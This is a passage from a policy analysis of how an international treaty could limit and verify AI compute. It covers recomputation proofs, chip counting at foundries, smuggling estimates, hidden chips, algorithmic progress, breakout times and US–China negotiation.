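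2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, while network taps record the traffic between servers.
3. Inspectors choose some steps at random. The developer repeats them and proves that the results match both sets of hashes.

Most of the estimated 2–10% overhead comes from making the arithmetic reproducible. The estimate excludes generating the proofs, and the system doesn't exist yet. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model processes each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, so the system would miss much of current frontier training.

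These proofs could be especially useful for a run limit, because the developer could prove that the run used fewer than a set number of FLOP. But such a proof covers only the run that the developer declares. Inspectors would still need another way to show that the same data center didn't do a second, undeclared run.

The software behind the proofs can also have flaws. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor found a serious bug in a library for one widely used kind of proof system. The bug would have let a cheater get false statements past one of the checks. The developers have fixed it, but a treaty would need a procedure for finding and repairing such bugs while monitoring continues.

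### Inspectors, whistleblowers and false alarms

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features on the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a regime with several could still work if one failed.

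They expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until there is substantial progress on the research problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret run on 100,000 chips would probably involve many engineers, while one on 290 might need only a handful.

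Most proposals for international agreements also rely on human inspectors. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and only three include rerunning declared jobs.

Inspections can deter cheating without making it impossible. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a government that signs an agreement wants to keep any violation secret. Inspectors need to catch such a government only once. It will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught is greater than what it expects to gain from cheating.

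For the same reason, false alarms could ruin an agreement. In the draft, a full system would check millions of jobs a day. Even if an innocent fault affected only one check in a million, it would cause several alarms a day. If inspectors dismissed them as faults, a cheat could pass off real violations as faults too, and if they treated each one as a breach, the agreement would soon collapse. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the operator must reveal at each stage. The long dispute over Soviet nuclear tests suggests that waiting until the first alarm would be unwise.

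### Chips that are not on the list

These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about, so an auditor can be right about those chips and still miss a violation on hidden ones. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the point that nearly every restriction on AI development, including approval before a training run, applies only to known chips.

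Even a very small share of missing chips would be enough for a large training run. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If 1.5% of the leader's stock were missing from the list, that would be 150,000 H100e, which could repeat the training of Grok 4 in 100 days. In an optimistic case where only 0.1% escaped monitoring, those 10,000 H100e could still do a run of 3.5×10^25 FLOP in the same time, 35 times MIRI's limit.

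The size of this gap also determines how good the monitoring needs to be. If 0.1% of chips are hidden, slowing training on the monitored chips by much more than a factor of a thousand would achieve little, because the hidden chips would then be the easier place to train. Beyond that point, governments would do more good by spending money on finding chips than on better proofs or faster wipes.

### Pilot projects and timetables

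Tests on working hardware have only recently begun. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the system, and the institute plans attacks on it without revealing them to Lucid in advance. They will publish the results even if the system fails.

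One aim is to estimate the computation from the chips' power use with an error of at most 10%. That would be progress, but it is too coarse for any of the limits in the table at the start of this section. The project should also detect network traffic above an agreed level and chips that someone has moved. Lucid says that its system will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

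Amodo's review of the field, which Lucid cites, found significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation. Most of the work needed to turn them into a working system was behind schedule, including securing the second computer and developing ways to confirm that network taps are properly installed. Adversarial testing of recomputation had not started.

| What has to be ready | Time needed | Estimate from |
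|---|---|---|
| Device that hashes a data center's traffic (demonstration) | A few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Attack-tested pilot on 16 chips | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| One version of FlexHEG | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Proofs for simple pre-training runs | About 3 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Verifiable rules for data-center computation | About 5 years | Harack and colleagues |
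| New chips designed for verification | 6–10 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

The estimates assume that somebody pays for the work and starts it promptly. AI may speed up some of the work, especially in cryptography, where researchers can measure progress easily. It would probably help less with installing devices in hundreds of data centers, or with persuading two rival governments that the devices are safe.

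A treaty signed before then would have to rely on inspectors and cruder restrictions. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cutting the power is always available as a last resort. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This requires almost no new technology and reveals no secrets, but the operator loses the use of those chips for as long as the doubt remains.

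## Can inspectors count the chips in use and the chips being made?

To check a limit on chip production or installed compute, inspectors need to know only how many chips there are, not what each one is doing. For a production limit, they count the chips that factories make after the treaty starts. For a limit on installed compute, they also have to find the more than 20 million chips that companies have already sold and track them as owners move, resell and scrap them.

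*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden data centers and training runs. A country can use five of them without its rival's permission: satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require the rival to let inspectors into data centers, chip factories or AI companies. The other two need chips that report where they are or what they are doing.

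### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors can't just count finished chips at the factory gate, because a plant could record good dies as scrap and package them elsewhere. They would need to keep accounts at each stage:

1. At the foundry, they count the wafers that enter and leave, and note which ones carry an AI chip design.
2. They multiply these by the number of dies on each wafer, which gives the largest possible output.
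3. They multiply the result by the yield, the share of dies that work.
4. At the packaging plant, they check that all the good dies arrive, and count the memory stacks that go into the chips.
5. They enter each finished chip in a register with its serial number and buyer.

The yield is the easiest number to falsify, because the foundry measures it. Suppose a plant processes 60,000 wafers a year with 80 dies on each, or 4.8 million dies. If half of them work, the plant can make 1.2 million two-die chips. If it reports a yield of 40%, it would declare only 960,000. It could secretly make the other 240,000, or about 185,000 H100e if they perform like Huawei's Ascend 910C.

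Inspectors could require the plant to hand over every rejected die. A yield of 40% would leave 2.88 million rejects, but the plant has only 2.4 million, so it would have to hand over good dies or explain the shortage. Inspectors could also check the memory accounts. At eight stacks per chip, the secret chips need 1.92 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, about as many as SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker to produce in all of 2026. To hide the chips, the foundry and the memory maker would both have to falsify their records in ways that match.

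Counting the chips being made is manageable because so few plants make them. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. Foundries are also easier to track than AI servers, because a leading-edge foundry takes years to build and a server can be moved by truck.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to spot, and a violation may not need a large building because developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

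Plan A would require chip factories to register and submit to inspections, and would put similar requirements on their customers. Astral Codex Ten compares this to how the United States regulates drugs like Xanax and Adderall, where both factories and pharmacies have to register.

### Closed supply chains

The factory count works best when the companies involved are in different countries and keep separate records. An H200 appears in the records of an American designer, a Taiwanese foundry and usually a South Korean memory maker. A Huawei chip with Chinese memory may appear in no records outside China, except those of the foreign machines and materials used to make it. Wasil and colleagues list domestic manufacture as a way to evade customs monitoring.

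Export controls make this problem worse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Congress is likely to pass a law by the end of 2026 banning the sale of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. These are the most advanced chipmaking tools China can still buy. The ban would slow Chinese chip production, but over time foreign suppliers would also know less about Chinese factories.

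Outside estimates of Huawei's chip production, given earlier, already differ by a factor of four for 2025 and a factor of eight for 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If Huawei made four times as much as they estimate, Nvidia would produce about six times as much as Huawei.

The uncertainty is greater for later years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that, under strict enforcement of US controls, installed compute in the United States by 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese firms could use if China's chip industry grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how China's factories will perform, which inspectors couldn't resolve in advance.

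Inspectors inside the plants would count chips much more accurately than outside analysts. But negotiators have to agree on the numbers before inspectors arrive. This matters more for a freeze on production, which requires an agreed figure for past output, than for a ceiling of, say, 1 million H100e a year, where inspectors can start counting from zero on the first day.

### Finding the chips already sold

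A limit on installed compute needs an opening inventory, a list of the chips that exist when the treaty starts. Governments could start with the chip designers' sales records, which show who first bought each chip. They would then require owners to register their chips and compare the two lists. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for chips that remain unaccounted for, using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a country hasn't declared.

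The closest thing to a trial chip count is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms such as Alibaba. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them.

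Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

The manufacturer couldn't at first find 37% of the chips that one large customer had bought, though they may all have been where they should have been. For a treaty inventory, inspectors would have to track down chips held by thousands of owners, some of whom would be trying to deceive them.

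Resale makes the sales records less useful. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Grunewald also gives an example from inside China, based on filings that the AI developer Moonshot disputes. An online liquor retailer's subsidiary reportedly sold banned servers to a drone distributor, which now rents them to Moonshot. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely chip routes into China, including purchases by universities.

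Owners of smuggled chips also have a reason not to register them, because registration could expose their suppliers. Governments could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare in the first few months. The United States would dislike rewarding smugglers, but unregistered chips would be a bigger problem for the treaty.

### How many chips were smuggled to China?

On December 1, 2026, Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, about Megaspeed in a closed interview. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in a statement prepared before the interview, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After 11 hours of questions, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached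 China.

The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), differs slightly. In it, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. He did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Two days later he told a Senate committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China, but again gave no number. The hearings made smuggling harder to deny, but they did not show how much there has been.

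The available estimates rely on indirect evidence:

- Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid on average, the difference would buy about 94,000 chips.
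- Grunewald cites a report that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's.
- Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips. At the earlier conversion of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e, that is 1.5 million H100e, and probably more if many of the chips are recent.

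The last figure is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate, though within its range. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

Trade statistics are easy to misread. According to Nanos and colleagues, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes next, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Many of the servers contain no AI chips. Nanos and colleagues suspect that AI chips are among the imports mainly because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones.

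Besides smuggled chips, Chinese companies use chips in other countries remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays an October 2026 estimate that this remote access amounts to about 1 million H100e in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An inventory by location would assign these chips to countries like Malaysia, so even an accurate one could understate the compute that Chinese companies can use. An American rule of November 2026 bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they couldn't legally buy, and requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The licences should at least leave better records of where new chips go.

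### Location checks, visits and power use

Once a chip is on the list, inspectors have to check that it stays where its owner says it is. They could start immediately with visits, serial numbers and security cameras. Unless they check serial numbers or seal the racks, an owner who expects two visits on different days could show them the same chips twice.

Chips could also report their location remotely. A server with a known position sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. So if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

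The weak point is the key, because if someone extracts it, a cheap device in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before location checks can be trusted. The method requires either new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, so it would help more with future chips than with the opening inventory. Inspectors would also have to find out why a chip had stopped responding. If the leader retires 2 million H100e a year, more than 5,000 would stop responding on an average day.

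Power and satellite evidence helps inspectors find large undeclared sites and test claims about declared ones. Grunewald gives an example from Thailand, where a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would need more than 100 megawatts, but the whole country has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity. Comparing the sales with the power supply should have raised suspicion.

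Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) combined such images with Huawei's documents to estimate that the campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment for AI. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e, that would be 286,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for the site is 81,000, mostly because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt and 286 megawatts is an upper estimate. An inspector who knew only the power supply could therefore be wrong by a factor of three or more.

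A government could also try to hide a data center. Wasil and colleagues mention building it underground, releasing its waste heat into a large body of water, and putting it inside a power plant, where its electricity use is harder to notice. The covert Chinese project in Plan A's scenario is under a hydroelectric dam, so it could use all three methods.

### How long a counting error lasts

Suppose inspectors miss 150,000 of the imaginary laggard's 1 million H100e in the opening inventory. They then monitor its factories and miss 5% of the 500,000 H100e it makes each year. As before, 20% of chips go out of use each year.

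| Years after the treaty starts | Hidden H100e missed in the opening inventory | Hidden H100e missed at the factories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 120,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 77,000 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 49,000 | 84,000 |

Under a limit on installed compute, both errors matter. Even if inspectors never missed another chip, a third of the original hidden stock would still be working after five years. If the owners maintained the chips well and only 10% failed each year, 89,000 would still be working then.

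A production limit doesn't cover existing chips, so only errors in counting new chips can undermine it. That error starts at zero and grows slowly, and inspectors can stop it from growing if they discover that a foundry has been understating its yield. A limit on installed compute also depends on the initial count of existing chips, which inspectors can correct only by finding the missing chips.

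The factory error still matters in the long run, because by the fourth year the laggard in this example has more hidden chips made in its factories since the treaty than left over from before it. A limit on installed compute therefore needs factory inspections as well as an inventory. Inspectors can also check the two counts against each other, since last year's stock plus new chips and net imports, minus witnessed retirements, should equal this year's stock.

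### What unmonitored chips could do

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s in one place without monitoring. At 40% utilisation, these perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4×10^15 FLOP/s. To reach their limit of 10^24 FLOP takes 10^24 ÷ (6.4×10^15) = 1.56×10^8 seconds, or about five years. That is as long as the average chip lasts at a 20% retirement rate. (MIRI's own figure of 730 days is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.)

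The allowance is safe only while the sites stay separate. A hundred of them would have 1,600 H100s and cost about $50 million, which any large government could afford. If they worked together as well as a single cluster, they would reach the limit in 18 days. Slow connections between sites would make them much less efficient, but even at a tenth of the speed they would finish in six months. The treaty would therefore also need to limit how many such sites one owner can have.

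The chips that an inventory misses could do far more. Plan A expects governments to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. The covert project in its scenario has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100e, or 0.25%. An optimistic estimate for all unmonitored compute is 0.1%. The table applies these shares to a world total of 39 million H100e, the earlier projection for the end of 2026, and assumes that one developer has all the missing chips.

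| Unmonitored compute | H100e | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world total | 585,000 | 2.0×10^27 FLOP |
| 0.25% | 98,000 | 3.4×10^26 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 39,000 | 1.3×10^26 FLOP |
| One site with 16 H100s | 16 | 5.5×10^22 FLOP |

Even if only 0.1% of the world's compute were hidden, those chips could do a training run 130 times larger than MIRI's limit. The missing chips could also be a much larger share of one country's compute than of the world's. If China has 10% of the world's compute and all the missing chips are there, 1.5% of the world total is 15% of China's.

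The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, some of whom wouldn't know about each other. Chips that a smuggler sells to customers who run chatbots are a much smaller problem than the same number of chips collected by a government for one project.

How much a hidden project matters also depends on what the treaty allows everyone else. One of Plan A's designers argues that a covert project with 500,000 H100e would progress slowly, because about half of the world's 200 million H100e, 200 times as many, would be doing AI research legally. They also think inspectors would very likely detect a project of that size. Under a treaty that shut down most AI chips, the same project could be the largest AI project in the world, so stricter limits need a more complete inventory.

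### What each count gives away

Factory inspections would expose commercial secrets. Rivals who learned a foundry's yield could tell how good its manufacturing process is and roughly what its chips cost to make. Wafer records could show which customers are ordering more and which new designs are on the way. Inspections also pose a smaller military risk, since foreign inspectors would learn how quickly a country could expand its chip supply in a crisis, and some plants may also make chips for weapons.

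Inspectors could avoid seeing some of this. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that keep company secrets private. The paper is mainly about checking whether anyone tampered with a chip during manufacture, but a neutral body could also count wafers and rejected dies and report only the total output.

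Inspecting chip plants also poses a diplomatic problem. Most of the plants that supply American companies are in Taiwan, so China would have to trust someone else's count or send its own inspectors to an island whose government it doesn't recognise. American inspectors would need similar access to SMIC, a company under American export restrictions.

Counting installed chips reveals less about manufacturing than counting chip production does, but it reveals more about the state. An adversary could use a complete list of AI data centers to choose targets, and armies and intelligence agencies use many of the same chips as companies. Location checks would reveal less than visits, because they may show only a chip's general area. Governments could also hand over the list in encrypted form and reveal only the entries that inspectors pick at random, although each visit would still reveal one site.

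Chips inside weapons are even harder to count. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile military devices. A treaty could leave out chips in drones and missiles, because those chips are usually too weak and scattered to train a large model. Leaving out military data centers would be much riskier. If the leader could exempt 1% of its stock, it would have 100,000 H100e that nobody else could inspect, enough for a training run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

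## Which limits would last?

A limit on compute will last only if it keeps restraining AI as technology improves and neither country can gain much by leaving first. Better algorithms weaken the restraint because they let developers train more capable models with the same permitted compute. How much a country gains by leaving depends largely on its breakout time, which is how long it would need to complete a forbidden training run.

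### How fast algorithms improve

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take 27 times as much compute, or 2.7×10^27 FLOP, to train with today's methods.

Threefold a year is a common estimate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the rate at about threefold to fourfold, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

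Two other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year for models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

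The last column of the table shows how long it takes to gain a factor of 500. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, so after that time a run within the limit could match Grok 4.

| Gain per year | Value of a fixed run limit after three years | Time to gain a factor of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4 times | 13 years |
| Threefold | 27 times | 5.7 years |
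| Tenfold | 1,000 times | 2.7 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 4,100 times | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 216,000 times | 1.5 years |

If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls by a factor of three each year from its release in July 2025, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match it in early 2031. At a factor of 60 a year, that would happen in January 2027.

The estimates differ partly because MIRI's includes post-training, while Gundlach's leaves out gains from more data and larger models. The broader measure seems more relevant to a treaty, because developers would use every improvement the rules allowed.

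However, a run limit might itself slow the gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, while the benefits of many other innovations changed little. The paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency up to 2023, and attributes close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more in larger runs. The remaining 10% corresponds to a gain of only about 2.4-fold.

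Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from using existing algorithms at a larger scale, and a run limit would stop that part. MIRI's estimate suggests the opposite, since it covers the low-compute models that a treaty would allow. Distillation may explain part of the difference, because developers of efficient models could learn from the outputs of much larger ones. That would be harder if nobody could train new large models. The calculations below assume threefold progress a year, which is a reasonable middle value, but the true rate under a treaty could be much lower or higher.

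### Algorithms under chip limits

Better algorithms also make a fixed stock of chips more useful. If the imaginary leader keeps 10 million H100e and algorithms improve threefold a year, its chips could do as much after three years as 270 million H100e could today. Under a limit on chip production, the stock itself could also grow, adding to that gain.

| What the treaty does | Leader's stock after three years | Value of the stock compared with today |
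|---|---|---|
| Limits only training runs, while production grows 2.5-fold a year | 76 million H100e | 206 times |
| Freezes production | 25 million H100e | 67 times |
| Freezes installed compute | 10 million H100e | 27 times |
| Stops production | 5.1 million H100e | 14 times |

Even a complete stop to chip production wouldn't offset threefold annual progress. That would require the stock of chips to shrink by two-thirds each year, and only 20% retire.

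The table probably understates the strength of chip limits, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. After three years of a freeze on installed compute, the leader has 7.6 times fewer chips than it would have had without a treaty. Gan's model of a pause assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. By that rule, research would be about 2.8 times slower, and algorithms would improve 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. A run limit would slow research much less, since researchers could still use every chip for smaller experiments.

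### How governments could lose control

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at MIRI and starts from MIRI's proposed agreement. The agreement's limit on training runs works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit are safe.

Training across many small sites could undermine the need for large clusters. A developer would divide one run among sites that are each too small to need monitoring, so the whole run would be illegal but no single site would stand out. Both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that make this more efficient. Barnett suggests several responses:

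- Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed.
- They could lower the size at which monitoring starts, although inspectors would then have to track many more owners.
- Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, which a skilled adversary might disguise.
- Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly.

Algorithmic progress makes all of these limits harder to enforce, because a secret project needs fewer chips each year. If progress went so far that one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, no limit on chips would work.

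Barnett therefore thinks governments need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly, which might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. States might also refuse to let foreigners into secret government programs.

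Secrecy might not help much either. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader proposed limiting the publication of AI research and stationing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other.

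Barnett lists 15 ways to lose control and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress, new methods that need far less compute, and the development or release of dangerous models. The spread of untracked chips is difficult but not hopeless to reverse. Political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, are among the easier to reverse.

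A dangerous model is hard to contain because it is easy to copy and run. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Nobody has found a way to prove to another government that every copy is gone. A limit on training runs therefore can't contain a dangerous model that was trained before the limit took effect.

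These ratings are Barnett's judgments, not measurements. He acknowledges that there is no clear point of no return, so he recommends acting early. That argument alone could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, but the steps he recommends now are fairly modest. Governments would track chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop monitoring and start talking to each other, but they would not halt AI development.

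### Who gets to change the limit?

A limit on training runs meant to hold capabilities constant has to keep falling because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 3.7×10^24 after three years. Negotiators could write a cut of two-thirds a year into the treaty, but nobody knows the right rate. After three years of such cuts, the limit would be about seven times stricter than necessary if efficiency had grown 1.6-fold a year, and 37 times too loose if it had grown tenfold a year.

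Someone therefore has to review the limit, and the voting rule matters. If both governments must agree to any change, either can block a cut. If one government alone can demand a cut, it can use that power to hold back its rival. MIRI's draft gives the job to a technical secretariat, which both governments would have to trust.

A formula could help decide how far to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Each year, for example, a joint laboratory could measure how much compute it takes to reproduce a reference model, and the limit would fall in proportion to that amount. But the laboratory could test only the algorithms it knew about, and each country would have a reason to hide its best ones.

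*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an outside critic's review of Plan A, argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's chips but barely covers how they would decide what to prohibit. In the plan's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

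The reviewer objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't simply win. Under Plan A, a failed negotiation could end with each country destroying the other's data centers, so before signing, governments would want to know what steps would come between the two. The reviewer also suspects that those steps would be hard to agree on, because a rule that suited one country would tend to deter the other, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

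One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that openness about research and the threat of retaliation would be better than the present situation, even without fixed procedures. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't address the concern that governments would refuse to sign one.

### How long a breakout would take

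Suppose that a treaty forbids a run of 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the size of Grok 4's. If the leader abandons the treaty and uses its whole stock of 10 million H100e at 40% utilisation, the run takes:

10^28 ÷ (10^7 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or 29 days

The last column below shows how long the same number of chips would take to train an equally capable model after three years of threefold progress.

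| Installed compute | Run of 10^28 FLOP | Equally capable model after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100e | 29 days | 1.1 days |
| 1 million H100e | 290 days | 11 days |
| 100,000 H100e | About 8 years | 107 days |

A country with 100,000 H100e could not complete the run today without buying more chips. If a fifth of its remaining chips retired each year, they would do only about as much work over their lifetimes as the full original stock could do in 4.5 years. After three years of algorithmic improvements, the country could complete the same run in a few months.

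The 29-day estimate for the leader is optimistic, because the leader would have to connect chips at many sites, stop serving customers and prepare the data in advance. Using only Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100e, it would need 263 days. The methods for training across many sites that worry Barnett would therefore also shorten the time a country with plenty of legal chips would need to break out.

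Under a run limit alone, the leader has a shorter breakout than the laggard. If the laggard secretly started the run, the leader could take up to 260 days to notice and still finish first. If the leader started it, the laggard couldn't finish first even if it found out immediately. The laggard therefore has little to gain by leaving first, but little protection if the leader does.

Breakout times would also shrink as both countries built more chips. If production in each grew 2.5-fold a year, the leader's breakout time would fall to four days after three years and the laggard's to 58 days, even without better algorithms. A freeze on installed compute would keep the times at 29 and 290 days unless algorithms improved. If both countries had to give up nine-tenths of their chips, the times would rise tenfold.

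If each country had 5 million H100e, both would need 58 days, and the one that started first would finish ahead by however long the other took to notice. With equal stocks, the weaker country would no longer be helpless, and the stronger one would lose its margin for error.

### What would China accept?

China is behind, so a freeze would require it to accept both a lasting disadvantage and a faster American breakout. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. According to an earlier essay in Lawfare, either country might fear that position because an opponent with unassailable AI-powered military dominance could annihilate it in a war.

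Goldstein and Salib think the United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that restrains both countries. The obvious thing to throttle is trade in chips and chipmaking equipment. The threat makes sense if it changes what China expects without a deal. A ratio of installed compute fixed at 7:1 might look attractive to China compared with the 23:1 that five years without chip trade could bring, even at 2026 production levels.

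But China was already holding back imports of H200s in November 2026, which suggests that a threat to stop selling them would have limited effect. China could also retaliate. The review of Plan A points out that China leads the United States in producing rare earths, batteries and transformers, among many other goods. And even if the threat got China to sign, China might leave as soon as it depended less on American technology, much as Japan left the naval limits once it no longer accepted the ratio.

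In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts that China would keep any agreement. McGuire led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. At the two governments' 2024 talks on AI safety, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow towards their first agreements.

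McGuire sees three options. The United States could let China catch up and hope it behaved well, wait for an AI disaster to change Chinese thinking, or tighten export controls to increase the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He prefers the third. He thinks that if China were far behind, it would want limits on American AI, and would comply because it feared being caught.

That reasoning is coherent, but it better explains why China might sign than why it would stay. A wider American lead in compute makes the United States' breakout time even shorter relative to China's, so China would have to rely more on American good faith. The arms control record isn't encouraging either, since the interwar treaties that the victors imposed had the most violations. It is also unclear whether Washington would keep up the pressure. In December 2026, Rhodium Group described American controls as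 caught between strict enforcement and a transactional approach to China, and considered a middle path more likely than either.

McGuire also says an agreement would be impossible to verify. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues instead that inspectors working alongside staff in labs and data centers could make a secret training run extremely difficult. This seems plausible for known sites, but inspectors there could still miss hidden chips. The article also expects that China would have strong incentives to accept an agreement if the United States slowed down first and offered audits in both directions.

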